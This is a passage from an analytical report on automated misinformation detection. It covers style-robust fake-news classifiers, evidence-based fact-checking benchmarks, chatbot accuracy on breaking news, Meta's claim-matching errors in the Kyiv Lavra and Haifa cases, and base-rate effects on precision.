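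In Wu and colleagues' tests, SheepDog's F1 on restyled articles was 81.0% on PolitiFact, 74.5% on GossipCop and 85.6% on LUN. RoBERTa, the model it builds on, scored 76.2%, 71.0% and 52.5%. SheepDog also outscored RoBERTa on articles that had not been restyled, by 1.0, 1.7 and 10.9 points.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the restyled training articles. Without them, scores on the restyled tests fell back to within a point of RoBERTa's, while removing the list of reasons lowered scores by less than a point. The lists add little information, since every true article gets an empty one.

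SheepDog seems to have learned to ignore one contrast in style without learning to check facts. When Tahmasebi and colleagues trained it on PolitiFact and tested it on ordinary LUN articles, its F1 was 66.3%, compared with 93.0% when Wu and colleagues trained it on LUN itself. Its resistance to changes in style also extended only partly to changes in emotional tone. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) found that its accuracy on PolitiFact fell from 88.8% to 84.2% on angry versions and to 71.7% on happy ones. On GossipCop, its accuracy changed by little more than a percentage point.

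Guo and colleagues' own detector also uses background notes that a language model wrote from the original article. It reached 75.6% on the happy versions, but a platform with only the reworded story couldn't produce those notes.

Like Wan and colleagues' SMF, Tahmasebi and colleagues' AdSent rewrites articles before both training and scoring. AdSent always rewrites them in a neutral tone. On neutral test articles, its F1 was 87.8% on PolitiFact and 78.3% on GossipCop, compared with 83.0% and 39.6% for SheepDog. SheepDog flagged 93% of the true GossipCop stories after they were rewritten in a neutral tone, so a neutral tone doesn't protect a true story from every detector. On ordinary PolitiFact articles, AdSent and SheepDog tied at 89.9%. AdSent's main drawback is its computing time. In a test on Chinese news, it used 14 GPU-hours, while the detector that *MANTIS* introduces used 0.17 because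 it doesn't rewrite anything before scoring.

Other methods choose training rewrites that target the detector's current weaknesses. In *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, Park, Han and colleagues (2024) have a language model propose new styles in each round. They keep a varied set that preserves the meaning and brings the detector close to guessing, and they report better results on both restyled and ordinary text. For each article, the MANTIS detector trains on the original and whichever of six prepared versions it currently classifies worst. The table compares F1 on ordinary articles with the lowest F1 across the three kinds of rewriting.

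| Detector | PolitiFact, ordinary | PolitiFact, lowest | GossipCop, ordinary | GossipCop, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 89.8 | 80.8 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| SheepDog | 87.7 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| AdSent | 89.9 | 86.5 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| MANTIS | 93.5 | 90.0 | 78.6 | 77.4 |

SheepDog did worse than the plain RoBERTa model on PolitiFact, even on ordinary text. The differences are uncertain because the test set had only 90 articles, but they suggest that SheepDog's advantage depends on who does the rewriting.

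MANTIS performed best, though much of its resistance to rewording came from training on unaltered articles. Before this training, the underlying Llama model switched to a wrong verdict under at least one kind of rewriting for 46% of the PolitiFact articles it had judged correctly. This training alone cut the figure to 12%, and adding the hardest rewrites cut it to 7.5%. Leaving the unaltered articles out of that mix lowered F1 on ordinary text by 4.3 points on PolitiFact and 3.4 on GossipCop.

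The same language model wrote the English rewrites for both training and testing, which probably inflates MANTIS's scores. On Wu and colleagues' PolitiFact articles, which a different model restyled, MANTIS's F1 was between 82.0% and 88.6%, and AdSent did better on two of the four sets. Even a detector that ignored style completely would need outside evidence to catch a mostly true story or the false sentence about Thessaloniki.

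## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Any encyclopaedia would show that the sentence about Thessaloniki is false, but a system that looks up evidence still has to find the right page, find the right passage and read it correctly. A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong verdict.

### From a post to a verdict

Take the bridge hoax again, with its caption "Our bridge fell this morning and the news is hiding it." An evidence-based checker typically works in six steps:

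1. It picks out a claim that evidence could settle, here that the photograph shows the town's bridge after a collapse this morning.
2. It splits the claim into questions, such as where the photograph comes from and whether the bridge is open today.
3. It searches for pages that may answer them.
4. It selects a few passages for a language model to read.
5. The model decides whether the passages support the claim, refute it, conflict with each other or don't give enough information.
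6. The model explains the verdict, and a program may check that the two match.

The right verdict is Refuted, because the town's bridge is standing and the photograph shows a different one. The table shows how a single mistake at each step could change the verdict.

| Step | Example of a mistake | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the claim | The system drops "this morning" and finds that an earlier bridge in the town fell in a flood | Supported |
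| Ask questions | It asks only whether any newspaper has reported a collapse | Not enough information |
| Search | It finds copies of the post but not the original photograph | Supported |
| Select passages | It leaves out the passage that gives the photograph's date and country | Not enough information |
| Decide | The model reads "bridge closed this morning for inspection" as confirmation | Supported |
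| Explain and check | The explanation says the photograph is foreign, but the model enters the wrong verdict | Supported |

Splitting a claim matters most when one answer depends on another. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. The evidence is in three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. A search for the original claim could easily miss the third passage because they have only France in common.

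Their own checker searches in two ways. One search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, and the other compares embeddings, so it could match "viaduct" with "bridge". The system then gives each passage the score

Σ 1/(60 + r),

where r is its position in each list, counting from 0. A passage in eleventh place on both lists gets 2/70, or 0.029. It beats a passage that tops one list and is missing from the other, which gets 1/60, or 0.017. A second model reorders the candidates, and the model that gives the verdict sees at most eight passages.

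### How FEVER and AVeriTeC score a checker

FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia. Its main score counts a correct Supported or Refuted verdict only if the system also returns a complete set of the sentences that the annotators used as evidence.

AVeriTeC is closer to real fact-checking. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), it contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and it adds a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. For each claim, the researchers who built it also provide about 1,000 web articles to search. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains the current scoring. A language model breaks the annotators' evidence into single facts and measures what share of them the system's evidence covers. The score over N claims is

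(1/N) Σ [verdict is correct] × [coverage exceeds the threshold],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't.

The best score in the 2025 contest was 33.17%, as Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. The score was low partly because teams could use only open models that ran on a single graphics processor, and had to return each verdict within a minute. The strongest commercial systems therefore couldn't take part. Scores from 2024 aren't comparable, because that contest scored evidence by how closely its wording matched the annotators' evidence.

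The weakest results were on claims without a clear answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that no system in the 2025 contest scored above 0.1 on "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". In a related 2026 contest on claims with images, the best score was 0.5455, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026). That contest used a different dataset, so its score doesn't mean that claims with images are easier to check.

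Accuracy alone is easier to achieve. *ClaimCheck* lists two older systems that searched for evidence and got 72% and 75% of AVeriTeC verdicts right, compared with 53% for GPT-4o without searching for evidence. But about two thirds of AVeriTeC claims are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would probably have beaten GPT-4o.

### Finding evidence and using it

Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 claims through each step, using a small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They first let the system search only the evidence the annotators had chosen, then the full collections, which were 5.4 million Wikipedia pages for FEVER and thousands of archived web pages for AVeriTeC. FEVER 2.0 contains claims that people wrote to be difficult. The table gives accuracy in percent.

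| Claims | Annotators' evidence only | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0 | 62.0 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2 | 57.0 |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0 | 36.0 |

On the Wikipedia claims, the extra pages did no net harm where evidence existed. The system judged 101 of those 128 claims correctly in both tests. The loss came from claims labelled "not enough information", where correct answers fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. In 48 of the 51 errors, the system found pages on the right subject, treated them as proof and gave a firm verdict. Some of these verdicts may still be right, since the annotators could have missed evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia.

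With AVeriTeC, the problem was instead that the model rarely received all the cited evidence. Of the 99 claims whose evidence cited web pages, only 39 had all of those pages in the collection, and the model received passages from every cited page for just six. The evidence was also harder to use because raw web pages had replaced the annotators' short answers.

The system sometimes failed even when it had the evidence. In the easier test, it answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, although the model had all the evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave no verdict on 15 of those 33, and automatic checks overturned its verdict on the other 18. One check, which looks for reported speech, blocked a correct verdict on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misread "states" as a verb. Seven of the ten verdicts this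 check blocked were correct.

Another claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model read the sentence that refutes this and correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but gave the verdict "supported". A check caught the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

More searching did not reliably improve scores. On AVeriTeC, an agent that chose its own searches scored 42%, compared with 36% for a simpler system, but made about 11 calls to the model per claim instead of one. On FEVER 2.0, the agent scored 52% and the simpler system 57%. These differences may be noise, because the simpler system changed its verdict on 32 of the 293 claims when the researchers ran it a second time. A platform using such a system could therefore give two identical posts different labels.

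Pavlíček and colleagues also gave the same passages to ten models. All ten sometimes answered "not enough information" when the annotators had reached a clear verdict. The model with 9 billion parameters did so least often, for 8% of such claims, compared with 13% for one with 122 billion. None of the ten is among the strongest current models, and the researchers had used the same claims while developing the system, so the study is more useful for finding weak points than for predicting how often a leading commercial agent would fail.

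### An agent and 82 photographs

Much stronger agents are already in use. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Mike Caulfield (2026) describes one that he tuned on a couple of hundred examples and then ran overnight on 82 new photographs from X. It wrote a fact-check of each one without help.

One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent identified Xbox copies on the shelf behind them and found that the publisher had announced a June 2005 release for the Xbox edition. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. Another picture showed the actor John Cena in a red dress. The agent found the original photograph from a film set, in which he wears a T-shirt and a checked skirt, and matched the truck and white car in the background of both pictures.

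Many of the other checks relied on earlier fact-checks of the same or similar photographs. The agent also couldn't read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images, so Caulfield checked a couple of pictures for it by hand.

Caulfield calls the results brilliant and expects every fact-checker to be supervising a largely automated process by the middle of 2027, but he writes that the output "requires human validation". This is one practitioner's account of his own system, with examples he chose and no measured error rate. It shows that an agent can find evidence most people would miss, but a platform would also need to know how many of the 82 verdicts were wrong.

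### Chatbots during breaking news

Most people who want a quick automated fact-check ask a chatbot. On X, they can tag Grok, the platform's own chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

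For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), researchers also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Such low agreement among the fact-checkers makes this a weak standard. The paper's abstract reports that Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts both had rated.

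Claims about breaking news are harder to check. In June 2025, during the Israel-Iran war and other fast-moving stories, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 11 chatbots on false claims. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 28% of their answers, gave no real answer in 12% and debunked the claim in 60%.

By February 2026, the best chatbots were very good at finding the day's news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. Four got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%. On one day's questions, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points when the researchers removed the answer options.

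The researchers then changed one detail in some of the English questions, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. The four chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions.

| Chatbot | Correct answers despite a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
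| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

A worried reader who asks "Why is the news hiding the collapse of our bridge?" also builds a false premise into the question. Each chatbot received only 100 altered questions, and newer versions have since replaced these models, but the size of the drop suggests that a chatbot's score on well-formed questions is a poor guide to how it handles misleading ones.

Open questions on contested topics also gave worse results. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

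### Why the chatbots get it wrong

Most of the errors on the BBC questions began in the search. In 39% of errors the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in 33% it had used a page on the right topic with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages, partly because the chatbots used English pages instead of Hindi ones. For instance, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English pages gave it as 10% to 12%.

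These results seem to conflict with those of Pavlíček and colleagues, whose model often failed even when given the evidence, but the tasks differ. An article usually states which city hosted a round of peace talks, so a chatbot only has to find the sentence. Judging a claim may also require arithmetic, an inference or a decision about what counts as proof.

In the first hours of a story there may be no reliable page to find, and chatbots then depend heavily on fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, during the war on Iran. Mentions rose from 3 on 27 February to 147 on 28 February, the day the war began, and reached 560 by the ceasefire on 8 April. After a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, some posts claimed that genuine footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced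 the footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its finding. Yet in a global survey, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations block AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for these systems, and another 22.6% don't know whether they do.

Chatbots can make major errors about a claim before a fact-check of it exists. In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing their own articles on them. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the trial gives no error rate.

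Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or videos. Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage of Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT attributed it to an Israeli news outlet and gave it a date in 2024. Some errors involved labelling real footage as fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and still did so after Full Fact had published its article. But every chatbot that had been wrong about a fake picture from a Ryanair flight answered correctly once the fact-check was online.

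OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used developer channels instead of their consumer products. Google added that the models were out of date, and that when it repeated the test on its website, the website debunked the same claims. But Full Fact's articles were probably online by then, so Google's test doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier. OpenAI also objected that the questions contained links to posts and not the images themselves. This objection is stronger, because a chatbot may never have received the picture it was describing.

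Images need more than one check. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) points out that a verdict may depend on the text, what the images show and whether someone has edited them. The bridge photograph is genuine, so it would pass a test for editing. A checker has to find where it first appeared, as Caulfield's agent did for the picture of Cena.

Chatbots also tend to give a verdict without identifying the evidence for it. In Wack and Warren's sample of requests from January and February 2026, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Indicator reasonably argues that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but that people shouldn't trust a single answer about fast-moving news or conflict images.

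### Memory, activations and sources

A language model can also judge a claim without looking anything up. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models released by early 2025 on about 6,000 claims rated on PolitiFact's six-grade scale. Answering from memory, the standard models had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, and extra reasoning helped little. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Gemini models did worse with search. The best score, 0.90, came when models were given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

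That last figure mostly measures whether a model can look up an existing answer, because the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the six most similar for 98% of the claims. Web search had some of the same advantage. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim in 46% of its answers, but a new rumour has no such article.

Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Fact-Checking*, tried to read a verdict from inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave the model each training claim twice, once followed by the answer "true" and once by "false", and subtracted the average activations h:

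v = mean(h with "true") − mean(h with "false").

If the model represents truth consistently, true and false claims should differ along the direction v. For a new claim, the system measures how far the model's activations lie along v, and a small neural network turns the result into a verdict. The system needs no search and only one pass through the model.

The table compares this method with simply asking the same model for a verdict. The figures are accuracy in percent.

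| Model | AVeriTeC, asked → activations | FACTors, asked → activations | LIAR, asked → activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 → 69 | 68 → 77 | 64 → 65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 → 68 | 57 → 79 | 63 → 69 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 → 65 | 56 → 74 | 64 → 71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 → 61 | 46 → 73 | 47 → 70 |

With only 100 test claims per dataset, a difference of a few points means little. The paper's text also swaps some of the FACTors and LIAR figures, so it's unclear which dataset had the larger gains. Still, several gains are too large to be chance. They don't prove that the models already contained the information needed to tell true claims from false ones, because the new method was also trained on 200 labelled claims per dataset. It may have learned how false claims in each collection are usually worded, as other classifiers do.

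On AVeriTeC, reading the larger models' activations worked no better than asking the models directly. The researchers attribute this to AVeriTeC's verdicts depending on documents outside the claim. This limit is hard to avoid for news, because a model's activations can't contain the fact that a bridge fell after its training ended. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, the chatbots' accuracy on English news questions dropped by 31 to 46 points. Latent fact-checking could help choose which claims to look up first with little computation, but it gives readers no source to check.

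### What a source can't settle

Looking up evidence addresses the central weakness of style-based detectors. Rewriting the bridge hoax to read like a news agency report doesn't change the information on the town's traffic page, and a frightened resident's true post can pass the check if a reliable page confirms it.

A checker's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the pages it uses as evidence. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly found no such reports. But it added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. A developer could restrict searches to established publishers, but the system would then find no support for a true local story that only a small website had covered.

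Mostly true stories also remain difficult, because a checker has to pick out the one false detail before it can search for it.

Sometimes a verdict is open to dispute even when the evidence is complete. In one case from Pavlíček and colleagues, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. The annotators thought this refuted the claim that it was a horror film, while the model's verdict was "not enough information". In four other cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators labelled those claims refuted, but the model's stated objection was that nothing in the passages showed whether the event had happened. Both readings are defensible, and better search results wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

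## Copying one fact-check to many posts

A fact-check can take days, and by then a hoax may be on thousands of accounts. Platforms therefore use claim matching to copy one verdict to many posts. Facebook's *Seeing the Truth* (2018) describes an early example, in which a fact-checker in France debunked the claim that pricking a stroke victim's finger to draw blood can save the person. Facebook then found more than 1,400 links on over 20 domains that repeated the claim. In December 2019 the company also began copying labels between Facebook and Instagram, according to Facebook's *Combatting Misinformation on Instagram* (2019). One organisation's verdict, even a mistaken one, can now affect posts almost anywhere outside the United States, where Meta no longer shows these labels.

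### How a program decides that two posts match

A program finds copies of a photograph by comparing fingerprints rather than looking for identical files, because saving a photograph at a smaller size changes nearly every pixel. One simple method computes the fingerprint by shrinking the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writing 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. The similarity of two pictures is the share of the 64 digits that agree. If 60 agree, the similarity is 0.94. Two unrelated pictures will agree on about half the digits by chance.

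Newer systems use embeddings, which work for text as well as images. The program usually compares two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when both point in the same direction. If a new post scores above the cut-off against a fact-checked one, the program copies the label.

Suppose a fact-checker has rated the bridge hoax False, and the program then meets these seven posts. The scores are invented.

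| New post | Similarity | Repeats the hoax? |
|---|---|---|
| Same photograph and caption, saved at lower quality | 0.99 | Yes |
| Photograph with a "BREAKING" banner | 0.93 | Yes |
| Rebuttal with "FAKE" stamped across the photograph | 0.91 | No |
| Cropped photograph, same caption | 0.86 | Yes |
| News report about the hoax, with a screenshot of it | 0.83 | No |
| Satirical version with a sea monster under the bridge | 0.80 | No |
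| Half the photograph, pasted beside the false claim | 0.77 | Yes |

A looser cut-off finds more of the altered copies, but it also labels the people who are correcting or mocking the hoax.

| Cut-off | Hoax posts labelled | Other posts labelled | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.85 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 57% | 100% |

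Even the strictest cut-off could attach the fact-check to an accurate use of the photograph. The copy in the newspaper that first published it ten years ago, with the right country in the caption, would score close to 1. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, by Pizzi and colleagues (2022), treats two images as copies if and only if they come from the same two-dimensional source. By that definition, a perfect matcher would pair the newspaper's picture with the hoaxer's, because only their captions differ.

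Matching by text can also copy a fact-check to a post with the opposite meaning, because "the bridge has fallen" and "the bridge has not fallen" can have very similar embeddings. Meta tries to avoid such mistakes by limiting matches to near-identical content.

Reading the words inside a picture can help. KInIT's *Multimodal Fact-Check Retrieval* points out that in many posts, all the text is inside the image. *PIXELMOD* (2024) combines image fingerprints with software that reads this text. It found more copies than fingerprints alone while keeping precision high. In the bridge example, this kind of system might learn to treat "BREAKING" and "FAKE" differently.

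### Meta's descriptions of its software

Facebook (2020) said its matcher, SimSearchNet, checks every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, billions a day, against databases that people curate. SimSearchNet is a neural network designed to find near-exact duplicates. The company later replaced it with SimSearchNet++, which can match images that have been altered in more ways.

Meta credits the newer version with "a very high degree of precision and improved recall", but that description includes no figures to check. Meta's *Detecting manipulated images* reports that, in a copy-detection contest, the edit that most often escaped detection was pasting a fragment of one photograph onto another.

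A precision figure for the matcher would normally measure how often two matched pictures share a source, so a label on the newspaper's old photograph would count as a success even if it was wrong about the newspaper's post. The figure that matters to users is the share of copied labels that are right about the post they appear on.

### The fire at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra

During a mass Russian attack on the night of 14 to 15 June 2026, a Shahed-type drone struck the roof of the Dormition Cathedral at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, an Orthodox monastery complex in Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* (2026). Russian authorities blamed an American-made Patriot missile.

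Pro-Russian accounts went further and claimed that Ukraine had staged the strike. As evidence, they posted two pictures of photographers supposedly waiting for it on nearby roofs. Paternoster and Thomas (2026), in *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged*, found a SynthID watermark in both pictures. The pictures also showed the cathedral with a green roof, but the real roof is brown.

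AFP, a news agency that fact-checks posts for Meta, examined these two pictures together with a third that showed the cathedral burning at night. Metropolitan Yevstratii Zoria, a spokesperson for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine, had shared the third picture during the attack, and many Ukrainian news outlets republished it. Zoria told The Kyiv Independent that he no longer remembered who had sent it to him and hadn't known it might be AI-generated. OpenAI's detection tool indicated that this picture also had a SynthID watermark, so it was probably generated or edited with AI.

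But the cathedral did burn, and Ukrainian outlets used the picture to illustrate a true report of the fire. Pro-Kremlin accounts presented it as the waiting photographers' shot. The same image therefore appeared with both a true claim and a false one.

Facebook and Instagram first restricted posts that contained the third picture. On 25 June, ten days after the strike, Instagram flagged one of The Kyiv Independent's own posts for this reason. The platforms then put "False information" labels, still citing AFP's fact-check, on posts with authentic photographs and accurate accounts of the fire. Meta ranked the posts lower, stopped recommending them and in some cases cut off the income from them. Ordinary users abroad also received the labels. SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026) reports that Nataliia Shknieieva in Sydney shared the news on Facebook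 and soon received a notice that her post was false.

AFP's fact-check had exposed fake evidence that the strike was staged, but Meta was attaching the fact-check to true reports of the strike. Some users suspected censorship, including Serhii Shumylo, an associate professor in Ukraine, who wrote that Facebook seemed to be conducting "a targeted operation" to block reports of the bombing. Meta told The Kyiv Independent that a technical error had put the ratings on the wrong content and that the company had removed them. The affected posts appeared to be back to normal when the newspaper published its article.

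### What the error may have been

Meta did not disclose what had gone wrong in its software. Several faults could have produced the same pattern:

- The cut-off may have been too loose, so that other night-time photographs of the burning cathedral counted as copies.
- An authentic photograph may have entered the database of rated images by mistake. Even a strict matcher would then have labelled every copy of it.
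- The software may have matched text about the Lavra instead of pictures.
- Some posts may have shown the questionable picture beside authentic ones, so that a label on the whole post seemed to condemn them all. This can't explain labels on posts without that picture.

All of these are guesses, but Meta's published rule supports the claim that there was an error. The company says it labels only content that is "the same or almost exactly the same", and a different photograph of the same fire is neither.

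The evidence for deliberate suppression is weaker. The labels came from a genuine fact-check that included a picture that also appeared in many accurate posts, which suggests an accident, and Meta reversed the labels after people complained. Still, users who suspected censorship could not test Meta's explanation.

A malfunction also doesn't fully explain the first labels. On posts that contained the third picture, the matcher had apparently found the right image, so a perfect copy detector would have applied the same label. The label was wrong because it marked a true report as "false information".

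### The Haifa video

A year earlier, on 15 June 2025, Meta's systems had failed in the opposite direction. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes the case in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). Two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a self-described news page on Facebook, with 161,000 followers, posted a video of ruined buildings under the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The person who posted it was in the Philippines.

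AFP had rated a very similar TikTok video false and AI-generated, and its stills were identical to frames in the Facebook version. The Facebook post still passed 700,000 views without a label. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. A misinformation classifier sent it to the fact-checkers' queue on the day it appeared, but no fact-checker got to it because Meta flags more posts than they can review.

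The remaining possible explanation was a failure in matching. The Oversight Board thought that Meta's "narrow approach to fanning out ratings" might explain why the post didn't receive AFP's verdict, perhaps because the added text made the video look different. This is also an inference. If AFP had rated only the TikTok video and no copy on Facebook, the matcher would have had no rating to copy. Weeks later, the Board found several versions of the video and related screenshots on Meta's platforms, all without labels.

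The Board agreed with Meta that the video didn't need to come down, since it was unlikely to lead to imminent violence. But it found that Meta should have added its "High Risk AI" label, which only the company's in-house policy teams can apply. Those teams looked at the post only after the Board had taken the case, and decided it was too late for a label to matter. The label wouldn't have demoted the video, but people who tried to reshare it might have seen a pop-up, which could have reduced its reach. Some Board members wanted such labels to come with demotion or removal from recommendations. The Board also criticised Meta for investigating the page only after the Board asked about it. Meta then disabled three accounts, which removed the page, which had been eligible to earn money from its audience.

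The Board thought that copying ratings to "a broader category of very similar videos" could have significantly limited the harm. But it did not include this among its seven formal recommendations, which mostly concern labelling and detecting AI-generated content.

The Lavra case makes broader matching look riskier than the Board's decision suggests. It would probably be safest for material like the Haifa video, which was entirely fabricated, so any post presenting it as live footage was false. Even then, the software would have to distinguish "Live now" from "This video is fake", since both might appear as text over the same frames.

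### Safeguards for copied verdicts

Separate labels for the image and the claim would address the part of the Lavra case that better matching can't. The third picture could have carried a notice that it was probably made or edited with AI, while the report of the fire stayed unlabelled. Similar cases keep occurring. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* found that newspapers had illustrated a real earthquake with pictures that were probably AI-generated. The Oversight Board mentions that Israel's foreign minister shared a probably AI-generated video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran, which really had been attacked.

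The reverse also happens. Ukrinform's *Russian Propaganda Fabricates Evidence to Cover Up Attack on Kyiv Pechersk Lavra* describes posts that paired a daytime photograph of Kyiv's St Sophia Cathedral with a night-time photograph of the Lavra fire, as if both showed the same building. A label about AI would not reveal this deception, because the posts mislead by pairing the two photographs.

Separate labels are not enough if they carry the same penalty. Meta already distinguishes False from Altered but demotes both equally. Its newer rules on AI-generated content come closer to a label for the image alone. InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from December, says that Meta is introducing an "AI content" label and will limit the reach of realistic AI-generated material that its authors don't declare. Meta admits that its detection makes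 mistakes, and it allows appeals. But someone who shares a picture without knowing its origin, as Zoria said he had, could still lose readers for an accurate report.

Another safeguard is to have a person approve the matches before a label spreads widely. Full Fact's tool already lets a fact-checker reject each bad match. A platform with thousands of matches could check a random sample instead. If a tenth of the matches are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one mistake. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 18%, so a small sample would usually catch a widespread failure but would often miss a rare one. A reviewer would spend a few minutes on each fact-check rather than on each post. To avoid delaying every label, the platform could label exact copies with the same caption immediately and hold only altered images and new captions for review.

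Finally, each copied label could keep a link to the rating it came from. If a fact-checker corrected the rating, a program could remove every copy of the label, restore the posts' ranking and cancel the strikes that the label caused. That would also remove the copied labels that Lead Stories can't remove itself.

This wouldn't have been enough for the Lavra posts, because AFP may have been right about all three pictures and had nothing to correct. The platform would also need a way to cancel a bad match on every affected post while leaving the original rating in place.

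## Base rates, thresholds and error counts at platform scale

Meta blamed a technical error for the wrong labels on posts about the Lavra fire. But even a detector that works as its developers intended can flag a larger number of accurate posts than false ones, because accurate posts far outnumber false ones on a platform.

### How a rare problem produces mostly wrong flags

Suppose a detector examines N posts with a base rate of π. It flags a share R of the misinformation (its recall) and a share F of everything else (its false-positive rate). It therefore makes πRN correct flags and (1 − π)FN wrong ones. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, so N cancels out:

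precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

A hypothetical platform has 100 million posts a day, of which 0.5% are misinformation, and uses a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 450,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Other posts | 1,990,000 | 97,510,000 | 99,500,000 |
| Total | 2,440,000 | 97,560,000 | 100,000,000 |

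Precision is about 18%, so more than four in five flags are wrong. The detector's accuracy is still 98%, though a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.5%.

Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would rise only to 20% even if the detector caught every false post. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 50,000 posts a day. That would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, one fortieth of the original.

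Researchers often test detectors on balanced sets, in which about half the items are false. On a balanced set of 10,000 articles, the same detector would correctly flag 4,500 and wrongly flag 100, for a precision of 98%. Precision is this high because the set has one true article for each false one, instead of 199.

Small test sets also can't show that a false-positive rate is low enough. The PolitiFact test set in the MANTIS comparison had 90 articles, so perhaps 45 true ones. A detector that wrongly flagged none of the 45 could still have a false-positive rate of about 6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, a developer would have to test the detector on about 6,000 true posts and get no false positives.

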